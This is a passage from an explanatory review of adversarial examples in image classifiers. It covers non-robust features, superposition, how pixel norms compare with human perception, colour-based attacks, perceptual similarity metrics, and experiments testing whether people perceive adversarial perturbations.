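| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

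Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is more surprising because the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned to label anything that looks like a dog as a cat would misclassify every ordinary dog.

The version with random targets helps distinguish this account from the tilted boundary. In the two-number example, random relabelling makes $x_1$ useless for predicting the new label, while the attack makes the sign of $x_2$ match it. A new linear classifier therefore learns to use only $x_2$. It will classify ordinary inputs correctly if their $x_2$ is ±0.05, but it can't tell them apart if their $x_2$ is always zero.

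Ilyas and colleagues also built training images that reproduced only the features a robust classifier used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way gained considerable resistance to attack, which suggests that the vulnerability depends on the training images as well as the training method.

Published replies narrowed the conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the small changes might also carry faint traces of visible features, from which the new network could learn. He attributed at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy with random targets to this leakage. Leakage cannot easily explain the result with fixed targets, where visible features lead to the wrong label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect quirks of one classifier rather than any property of the data. They did not transfer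 to other networks, and a new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of the vulnerability, and that it will persist as long as networks can use them.

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment differently. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a short distance $\epsilon$ below the cats and the same distance above the guacamoles. The attack moves each cat down by $2\epsilon$, through the boundary, and relabels it "guacamole". The second network has to put its boundary above this relabelled point, say by $\epsilon$, which is again $\epsilon$ below the original cat. The same happens in reverse for the guacamoles. The two boundaries end up in nearly the same place, so the second network classifies ordinary cats correctly even though it never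 trained on a cat labelled "cat". This explanation doesn't require ordinary images to contain faint predictive patterns, but it does require the boundary to bend around the data as the dimpled picture assumes.

Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible and identify non-robust features with the off-manifold directions. This can be only loosely true, because a pattern that predicts the label in real images must vary among those images, so it cannot lie strictly off the manifold. It may still lie along a direction in which images vary too little for an autoencoder to capture.

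Non-robust features may also be familiar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small, highly predictive parts of visible things, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. An attack could then disturb the network's response to the whiskers without visibly removing them, using a pixel change that people would have no name for.

### Features that share directions

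The remaining account concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer turns an image into a list of activations, and many researchers think that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more features if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

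$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j),$$

where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $v_i$ is its direction (taken to have length 1). The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small, because few features are active in any one real image. An attack can activate many at once. If a hundred unrelated features each overlap with the target by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 raises the reading for the target by 0.5.

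*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an artificial task. Each input is a set of numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network must compress the evidence into a narrow middle layer before choosing a label. The researchers could recompute the correct label after every change to the input, so they could distinguish a real change of class from a network error.

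When the middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions that the overlaps predicted, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). This agreement is weak evidence because the predicted direction is the gradient of a linear score, which any competent attack should find. Widening the layer is a better test. With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

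The overlaps also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. In one example, the change that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", consistent with the overlap between those labels' directions. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on labels other than the original and the target was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions. It fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each label. But the network with the two-dimensional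 layer classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the wider one. Attacks on the wider network still succeeded, so overlap between the labels' directions explains little of why the more accurate classifier is vulnerable. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain more. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but do not claim that it is necessary.

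Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples may be caused mainly by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In small networks with 20 dimensions for up to 100 features, they varied how often each feature occurred, which changed how many the network stored. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

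The features of a real network are not known in advance, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to look for them in ResNet18, an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers they examined, attacks using projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. This increase fits an attack that works through many unrelated features, which would explain why the change looks like noise. However, reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, and no one can yet adjust superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness changes as a result.

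### Gaps in training and patterns people do not use

If the data never vary along the faint direction, the classifier's weights there are left over from random initialization. The perturbation then reveals a gap in training and carries no information about how lab coats differ from anything else. If the direction is instead a non-robust feature, the perturbation contains a pattern that does distinguish the classes in real images, and a classifier trained only for accuracy should learn it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

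Superposition falls between the two, because the network has learned and needs the features, but they affect an unrelated label as a side effect of being packed together. The linearity argument is compatible with both, because small changes add up in the same way whether the weights are leftovers or reflect a real pattern.

More than one of these causes can operate in the same classifier, so *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Transfer to other networks does not show that a perturbation contains a predictive pattern. Separately trained networks should share real patterns more often than accidents, but networks with similar overlaps between features also share adversarial examples. The relabelling experiment is more direct, but it needs a whole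 training set of altered images, so it cannot show whether the change in a single altered photograph of a lab coat exploits an accident of training or a real but invisible difference between lab coats and other things.

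## Pixel distance and perceived difference: the recoloured garment

Take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, in which a red shirt covers 6,400 pixels, or about an eighth of the picture. Each shirt pixel has the values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for red, green and blue. Recolouring the shirt blue changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Compare this with a change that moves every value in the photograph up or down by 1/255, one level on the 8-bit scale. (The figures are illustrative arithmetic. A real shirt has folds and shadows, and a real adversarial change is less even.)

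| Norm | Red shirt to blue | 1/255 in every value | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 12,800 | 150,528 | recolouring |
| L1 | 8,960 | about 590 | faint change |
| L2 | about 79 | about 1.5 | faint change |
| L-infinity | 0.7 | about 0.004 | faint change |

Under L2, recolouring three pixels of the shirt is a larger change than altering the whole photograph by one level. Under L1, it takes more than 421 recoloured pixels to exceed that change, and under L-infinity, one is enough.

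If both changes took the photograph across the boundary, a search under L1, L2 or L-infinity would select the faint change over the recolouring. The recolouring is smaller under L0, but a search under L0 would be unlikely to find it either, because it can instead give a few scattered pixels extreme colours. Elliott and colleagues note that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough.

A more robust classifier would not easily reverse the ranking. The faint pattern could grow to about 52 levels in every value, which would look like heavy static, before its L2 length matched that of the recolouring. The blue shirt would become the nearest boundary point only if the classifier kept its label under every such pattern.

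### Visible, nameable and relevant to the label

People may call a change meaningful because they can see it, because they can name it, or because it bears on the label. A change can meet some of these criteria and not others. If a red T-shirt turns blue, anyone can see and describe the difference, but it is still a T-shirt, and a garment classifier should give the same answer for both. But whiteness is part of how people recognise a lab coat. If the coat turned red, they might call it an overcoat or a dressing gown, so this change may be visible, nameable and relevant to the label.

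Whether a change is relevant depends on the labels as well as the picture. If the labels were football teams instead of garments, the colour of the shirt might determine the correct label.

A classifier may also use features that are irrelevant to the label. Suppose that turning the T-shirt blue changes the classifier's answer. Colour is irrelevant to whether the garment is a T-shirt, so the result reveals a dependence that the classifier should not have, in terms that a person can understand. A counterfactual can therefore be a good explanation of the classifier even if the change it shows makes no difference to what the object is.

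### Classifiers that respond to colour

Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022) report a case of this kind with footwear in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*. They used 300 pictures to train and test a small network that distinguishes shoes from other footwear, and it classified 94% of the held-out pictures correctly. Their search for counterfactuals adjusts the inputs of a generative model with three aims: a picture that a second network classifies as real, a small change to the generator's inputs, and a large change in the classifier's output. These aims conflict, so the search returns a set of compromises instead of a single answer.

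Starting from a picture of a man's shoe, the search returned 100 altered pictures. Del Ser and colleagues print eight of them, which keep the shoe's shape but replace its colours with a more uniform one. They conclude that the classifier is very susceptible to colour, and that the search had to preserve the shape to keep the pictures plausible.

One shoe is weak evidence for this, and the generator may account for part of the result. Del Ser and colleagues used BicycleGAN, a network that turns one picture, such as an outline drawing, into many possible photographs. If the outline stayed fixed, the search could change only colour and texture, so the generator's design would explain why the shape stayed constant. The pictures would still show that colour alone can affect the classifier's output, but not that colour affects it more than shape does.

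*ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) tested how colour changes affect the labels given to thousands of photographs. The method first uses a segmentation network to identify the regions of a photograph. It then converts the colours to Lab, a colour space with one number for lightness, one for the position between green and red, and one for the position between blue and yellow. It keeps lightness fixed and adds random amounts to the other two numbers. Sky, water and plants get only colours from a natural range, people keep their original colours, and everything else can turn any colour. The colour shifts start small and grow until the label changes or the attempts run out.

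ColorFool changed ResNet50's label for 91.7% of 3,000 ImageNet photographs and AlexNet's for 99.5%. The recoloured pictures made for ResNet50 also changed AlexNet's label 59% of the time, compared with less than 2% for DeepFool's pictures. Part of that gap is probably because ColorFool makes larger changes, which are more likely to disturb any classifier. Still, the two networks evidently share a sensitivity to colour, whereas the nearest boundary point found for one gives little information about the other.

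ColorFool would probably not recolour a T-shirt in a portrait, because segmentation networks normally count clothes as part of the person wearing them. Papers disagree about whether its pictures look natural. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues scored them with a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality, but did not ask people to rate them. The recoloured ImageNet pictures scored as well as the originals (5.24 and 5.23 for the attack on ResNet50). *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes ColorFool's pictures as unrealistic and easy to notice.

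Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) asked people about their altered images in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. Their colour attack, cAdv, uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs and accepts hints about which colour belongs where. The attack removes a photograph's colour, then adjusts the hints and their positions until a classifier gives the recoloured picture a chosen wrong label. To keep the picture believable, the attack starts with hints from the original in places where the colouring network is confident about the colour, such as a grey road. It has more freedom with things that come in many colours, such as umbrellas. Against ResNet50, it achieved the chosen label on 99.8% of photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

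In the user study, 598 crowd workers saw pairs of photographs, one altered and one original, for three seconds each. They had to pick the realistic one, so a score of 0.5 means they could not tell which it was.

| Attack | L2, scaled by image size | L-infinity | Share of choices for the altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.026 | 0.054 | about 0.50 |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 0.030 | 0.051 | about 0.50 |
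| The same, with a looser limit | 0.119 | 0.347 | 0.33 |
| Texture from another photograph | 0.041 | 0.198 | 0.43 |
| Colour (cAdv) | 0.071 | 0.448 | 0.47 |

The texture attack made smaller changes than the colour attack by both norms, but people chose its pictures less often. So neither norm correctly ranks the attacks by how realistic their pictures look. Bhattad and colleagues also call the colour changes imperceptible, but the study does not establish this, because its score measures whether the new colour is plausible. A viewer may see at once that an umbrella is red in one picture and green in the other without knowing which is the original.

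Bhattad and colleagues learned more about the classifier when they removed the realism constraint and let the attack adjust the colouring network itself. When the target label was "golf cart", the attack spread a green tint over the whole picture. When the target was "tench", a fish, it turned the grey road around a car blue, although the car remained easy to see. Photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass, so the researchers suggest that the classifier has learned to associate certain colours with certain labels. A blue road has no bearing on whether a car is a fish, but people can see and name the change, and it suggests what the classifier may be using.

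The blue road's effect may also come partly from a gap in the classifier's training. The attack produces patches in which the colour changes but the brightness does not. Most colour changes in natural photographs occur along edges, so the classifier may never have encountered such patches. The tint matches the target label, which favours a learned association, but Bhattad and colleagues left a proper test to later work.

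### What people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the norms directly against human perception. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step, stopping when the picture first looked different from the original. There were ten kinds of change, including scattered dots, rectangles and two adversarial patterns. If perception followed a particular norm, all the changes to a photograph should become noticeable at the same length under that norm. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the data from the 42 who passed every attention check. Some of the median lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 255, were:

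| Norm | Photograph | Noticed at a short length | Noticed at a much greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | panda | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | gradient-sign pattern: 1,068,581 |
| L2 | macaw | projected-gradient pattern: 1,049 | equal step in every value: 4,402 |
| L-infinity | cat | square of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 | rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 |

L0, the number of changed values, also fails to match perceived difference. People noticed changes to very different numbers of values, and each change became noticeable only once it was strong enough.

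Norms with other exponents also ignore where in an image a change falls, although location affects whether people notice it. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by equal steps, either at random places or around the eyes. Every norm of this family gives the two patterns the same length at the same step, but the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at step 37 and the scattered one at step 62. Of all the measures tested, the 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the changes, best approximated perceived difference.

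The study used only three photographs, and participants were looking for a change, but it gives a rough scale for the shirt example. The macaw's adversarial pattern became noticeable at an L2 length of 1,049, an average of about two levels in each of the picture's 268,203 values. Most people would probably miss a change of one level per value.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, separate two assumptions behind the use of Lp-norms. One is that images that look alike must be close in Lp distance, and the other is that images close in Lp distance must look alike. Slight rotations and shifts disprove the first. In two examples with 32-by-32-pixel images, such changes moved the image an L2 distance of at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4, and changed at least one value by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

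Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 399 participants to test the claim that pictures separated by a small pixel distance look alike. Asking people how similar two pictures are is ambiguous, so they asked each person to choose one of ten labels instead. One group saw the originals, another saw pictures altered to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered to mislead people too. All the alterations stayed within limits comparable to those in earlier work on adversarial examples. In the L0 study with handwritten digits, changing about 4% of the pixels (some 31 out of 784) reduced people's accuracy to 3%, which shows that a small norm does not guarantee that a picture still shows the same thing.

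### Small changes that alter the true label

The digits that misled people in this study also misled the network. A classifier can fail in a different way, called excessive invariance, by keeping its original answer when a small change alters what a picture shows.

In an invented example, a handwritten 4 with an open top is drawn in white on black. Closing the gap turns it into a 9. If this changes ten pixels from 0 to 1, the L2 length of the change is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Moving the original 4 sideways by one pixel leaves it a 4, but might switch 60 pixels between black and white, a change of length $\sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7. If we train a classifier to tolerate this shift by giving the same answer for every picture within that distance of the original, it must also call the 9 a 4.

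*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about photographs, where removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see with little effect on the norm. Sharif and colleagues warn that training a network to keep the same label for all changes within a fixed norm may make its labels differ from the ones people would give.

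The search for a counterfactual cannot reveal this failure. The classifier still labels the closed-up 4 as a 4, so the search continues to a more distant picture. The explanation omits the change from 4 to 9, which is visible, nameable and relevant, because the classifier does not respond to it. A large distance to the decision boundary can therefore also be a fault.

### Distances built to match perception

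If the norms match perception poorly, an obvious fix is to replace them with a perceptual distance, which is designed to agree with human judgements of similarity. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses people's judgements directly in the search, and reports that the search needs only a few rounds. Most researchers prefer a measure that a computer can calculate.

Colour-difference measures compare pixels in a colour space such as Lab, whose designers tried to make equal distances look like equal differences. The simplest version is the Euclidean distance

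$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2},$$

where $L$ is lightness and $a$ and $b$ are the two colour coordinates. With the standard conversion from screen colours, the red and blue of the shirt are about 136 apart. Changing a mid-grey pixel by one level gives a difference of about 0.4, and people can barely see a difference of 2.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two pictures, usually after conversion to grey. For windows $x$ and $y$ it is

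$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The result is 1 for identical windows and falls when their brightness, contrast or pattern differs. The score for a whole picture is the average over its windows.

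Converting the photograph to greyscale removes much of the difference between red and blue. The shirt's brightness drops from about 0.25 to 0.15, which gives an SSIM of about 0.89 inside the shirt. The average SSIM over the whole photograph is about 0.985, ignoring the shirt's edges. The recolouring is therefore a drastic change by colour difference but a slight one by SSIM, although both measures are meant to follow human vision.

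Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network. The procedure is:

1. Run both pictures through an image network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of activations to length 1 and subtract one picture's list from the other's.
3. Multiply each entry by a weight, square the results and add them up. The weights come from training on human judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks more like a reference.
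4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

It is hard to say in general which measure best matches human perception. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) compares fifteen measures using human ratings of adversarial pictures. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, neither SSIM nor a distance based on a network's activations matched what people noticed.

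Learned measures also have adversarial examples. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with a reference picture and two others, where people and the measures rank the same one as more similar to the reference. Imperceptible changes then often reverse the measures' ranking but not people's. *R-LPIPS* (2023) searches for changes that maximise the LPIPS distance without moving any pixel value by more than 0.05, and finds small changes that produce large distances. That limit is nearly 13 levels on the 8-bit scale, so people might well see some of these changes. The paper also proposes a version of LPIPS that resists such attacks better.

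A counterfactual search would be more vulnerable to the opposite error, where a measure assigns a small distance to a change that people find obvious or ugly. Because the search minimises distance, it would tend to find such cases.

Measuring perceived difference more accurately would not by itself lead the search to the recoloured shirt. Even a perfect measure would put an invisible change at a distance of zero and the blue shirt far away, so the nearest picture with another label would be an invisible adversarial example whenever one existed.

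LPIPS and similar measures may also help because they differ from human vision. They depend on a network's activations, which may change a great deal in response to a change that people cannot see. This is a defect in a model of human sight, but in a search for counterfactuals it increases the penalty on changes that exploit a network's fragility.

### The perceptual ball

Elliott and colleagues apply this idea using the activations of the classifier they want to explain. They start from the common complaint that deep networks can amplify small changes. For example, a change of 0.01 that doubles in each of ten layers grows to 10.24. They reason that an adversarial change relies partly on this growth, so a search that penalises large differences in the middle layers should find a different kind of change.

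Let $M(x')$ be the score of the original label minus the highest rival score, and let $C^{(l)}(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for picture $x$. The search minimises

$$(M(x') - T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_l \|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

In most of the experiments the target $T$ is −2, and the weights are $\lambda' = 10{,}000$ for the activations and $\lambda = 1$ for the pixels. The procedure is:

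1. Run the original picture through the classifier and store its activations in the chosen layers.
2. Run the altered copy through the classifier and compute its margin $M$, its activations and its pixel distance from the original.
3. Adjust the pixels to reduce the weighted sum, and repeat from step 2.
4. Average the squared change over the three colour values of each pixel, and blur the result to obtain a heatmap.

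Penalising the activations confines the altered picture to a ball around the original, measured in activations instead of pixels. This is the perceptual ball.

The earlier example with a visible feature $x_1$ and a faint feature $x_2$ shows how this can redirect the search. The score was $x_1 + 20x_2$ and the input was (1, 0). Suppose a middle layer contains $x_1$ and $20x_2$ as separate activations. Changing $x_2$ by 0.05 then adds as much activation distance as changing $x_1$ by 1, and the nearest boundary point by that distance is (0.5, −0.025), the same as after rescaling by spread. But the penalty has this effect only if the faint feature is already amplified in the chosen layers. If the amplification happens later, the search can still reach the boundary mainly by changing the faint feature.

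Elliott and colleagues tested the heatmaps in four ways. In the localisation test, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region and counted an error if that box overlapped too little with the object's true box. In the deletion test, they replaced the most highlighted pixels with grey and measured how quickly the label's score fell. In the insertion test, they restored those pixels to a blurred picture and measured how quickly the score rose. In the pointing test, they checked whether the most highlighted point lay on the object.

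| Test | Pixel distance only | With the activation penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pointing, original picture size | 81.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |

Multiplying the change by the gradient reduced the localisation error further, to 0.41. The activation penalty improved the result in every test, but the resulting heatmaps did not always beat other kinds. The small advantage in localisation is also somewhat uncertain, because Elliott and colleagues chose the layers using the first 1,000 of the 2,000 test pictures. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the highlights spread away from the object and mostly vanished, so the heatmaps depend on what the classifier has learned.

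For a picture of a lawnmower, the heatmap included the legs of the person behind it, and for a tricycle it included the children nearby. These may be errors of the method, or the classifier may use the people as evidence for the object.

Despite the penalty, the altered pictures still look the same as the originals. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the way many slight changes add up. The penalty concentrates the change on the object but doesn't make it visible or nameable. For the photograph of the lab coat, such a heatmap might well highlight the coat, but it could not show that the coat should be red.

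## What people see in adversarial images

An adversarial photograph of a lab coat looks the same as the original, but the change in it could still mean something to people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that some of these changes contain patterns that really distinguish one class from another. If so, human vision could also respond to them, though too weakly for anyone to notice. Researchers have tested this by showing people altered pictures and making them choose between labels.

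### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had 38 people classify photographs as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. They altered the photographs to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, which is visible on a screen. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast noise patterns. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

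People made more mistakes when the attack had pushed a picture towards the other class. The change might simply have degraded the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested pictures with the change added upside down. A flipped change is just as strong, but it altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Accuracy was lower with the real attack than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person sorting one pair of classes.

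Another test offered people only wrong labels. For example, they saw an aeroplane altered by up to 40 levels towards "dog" or towards "cat", and had to choose between those two labels. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the attack's target more than half the time. Making the aeroplane harder to recognise would not by itself produce a preference for the target, so the change must contain something that human vision associates with the target.

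The effect is modest. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data and estimated that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the pictures generally do not fool people who have unlimited time to look. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to sort the cats and dogs, the error rates were 13.5% with the real attack and 8.9% with the control. They concede that a change of 32 levels may work partly by hiding details that people need.

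### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can tell which label a network gave a picture. They recruited 1,800 people online across eight experiments. In most of these, they told participants that a machine had given the pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant responded.

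More than half of the experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. These are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far, because they are not slightly altered versions of an original photograph. The other experiments used handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with an adversarial texture.

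Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with it.

| Pictures | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
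| 48 patterns | machine's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 48 patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 48 patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 pictures of coloured static | 8 pictures for a given label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
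| 106 textured objects | machine's label and a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels, a participant counted as above chance after matching the machine on just two of the 48 patterns. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would have done so by guessing at random. The actual figures, 88% and 90%, are well above that, so the agreement is not an accident, but it amounts to about five patterns out of 48. None of the 335 participants matched the machine on even half of them. A few pictures also account for much of the agreement. The pattern that the network labels "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, but for 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was no better than chance.

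Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using features such as colour to rule out labels. The network classifies one of the patterns, a fluorescent orange curve, as a "volcano" with over 99% confidence. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other labels are random, so the researchers also tested it against "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain an orange curve. Across ten patterns and 200 people choosing from four labels, average agreement with the network was 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they shared features with the pattern, compared with 25% by chance.

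Their other experiments varied the pictures:

- For each of ten labels, they compared the pattern that people had judged most like the object with the one judged least like it. With four options, agreement was far above chance for the better patterns and below chance for the worse ones, although the network was equally confident about both.
- They showed 198 people patterns made to fool a classifier of objects or a classifier of handwritten digits, with ten labels to choose from. Agreement was 26% for the object patterns and close to the chance level of 10% for the digit patterns.
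- They generated new static-like pictures and asked people which of three matched a label. Agreement was at the chance level of one in three, and no single picture did significantly better.
- They selected 20 patterns to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. Agreement among 200 people was still above chance with random alternatives and slightly below it with competing ones.

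The researchers picked the competing labels by eye, so the low agreement figures depend on their choices, just as the high figures depend on labels picked at random. This supports their main point, that people's agreement with the machine depends heavily on the alternatives they are given, whereas the network chose its label from a thousand.

Neither paper tested the kind of change found by searching for the nearest boundary point. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggested that the limits of the eye might explain this better than any difference in how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that people can see many adversarial patterns clearly and still find nothing in them that resembles the label.

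### Small changes and unhurried choices

Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, closer to those in research on attacks. Even at 16 levels, people made few mistakes when asked to label a single picture. To detect a weaker influence, the researchers showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as the participant wanted, and asked questions such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both copies showed the same object, so participants could not use it to choose between them, and random guessing would produce a given answer 50% of the time.

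The test had three versions, each with about 390 people. One compared two copies of a cat photograph, one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. People might have solved this by choosing the sharper copy, so another version compared a change towards a wrong class with the mirror image of that change. In the last version, the attack pushed one copy of, say, an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked which copy was more cat-like in some blocks of trials and which was more truck-like in others. If they had picked the less distorted copy each time, they would have given the same answer to both questions.

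In all three versions, people tended to make the choice the networks predicted, for every class tested, and the bias grew with the size of the change. In the omelette version, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials with changes of 2 levels. A network that had not been used to make the pictures made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

If each of the four sizes came up equally often, that 52% is based on roughly 9,300 answers, and chance alone would typically shift the result by only about half a percentage point. The effect is therefore very probably real, but it is tiny. People would also be right 52% of the time if the change determined their answer on 4% of trials and they guessed on the rest, since half of those guesses would be right. For the network, the share of trials determined by the change would be about 71%.

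The type of network made some difference. When 396 people compared copies altered by 16 levels, they preferred those made with self-attention networks to those made with convolutional networks. Self-attention networks relate distant parts of a picture directly, while convolutional networks build up from small neighbourhoods. The self-attention changes followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

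### What a forced choice measures

If people are asked whether a photograph of a lemon is more like the sun or a filing cabinet, nearly everyone will choose the sun, though no one thinks the lemon is the sun. If "banana" is added to the options, many will switch to it, although the photograph hasn't changed. A forced choice measures which of the available answers fits best, even when none of them fits.

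That makes it a sensitive way to detect bias. If people guess when they see nothing relevant, their answers should split evenly, so a reliable tilt towards the attack's target shows that the change affects them in that direction. The flipped changes and reversed questions rule out some simpler explanations. But such a tilt doesn't show that people see the object as a member of the new class. Zhou and Firestone draw this distinction, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Their participants, like the networks, had to pick a label anyway.

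Choosing the right answer also does not show that people would accept the picture as an explanation. Someone who picks the more cat-like omelette 52% of the time probably could not say what makes it more cat-like, and would learn nothing from it about why a classifier changed its label. Even a visible pattern might not help. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them.

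A stronger test gives people several possible answers, including the original class, and checks whether they abandon it for the intended one.

### Changes guided by robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a test of this kind with 119 people. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise patterns afterwards, and chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Random guessing would pick any given category about 11% of the time. The researchers altered the pictures using either an ordinary ResNet50 classifier or versions that had been adversarially trained, so that small changes to a picture no longer altered the label they gave it.

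They limited each change to an L2 length of 30, for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a change of that length shifts each value by about 20 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and recolouring the red shirt in the earlier example took a change of length 79. People still recognise objects well when random noise of length 30 is added.

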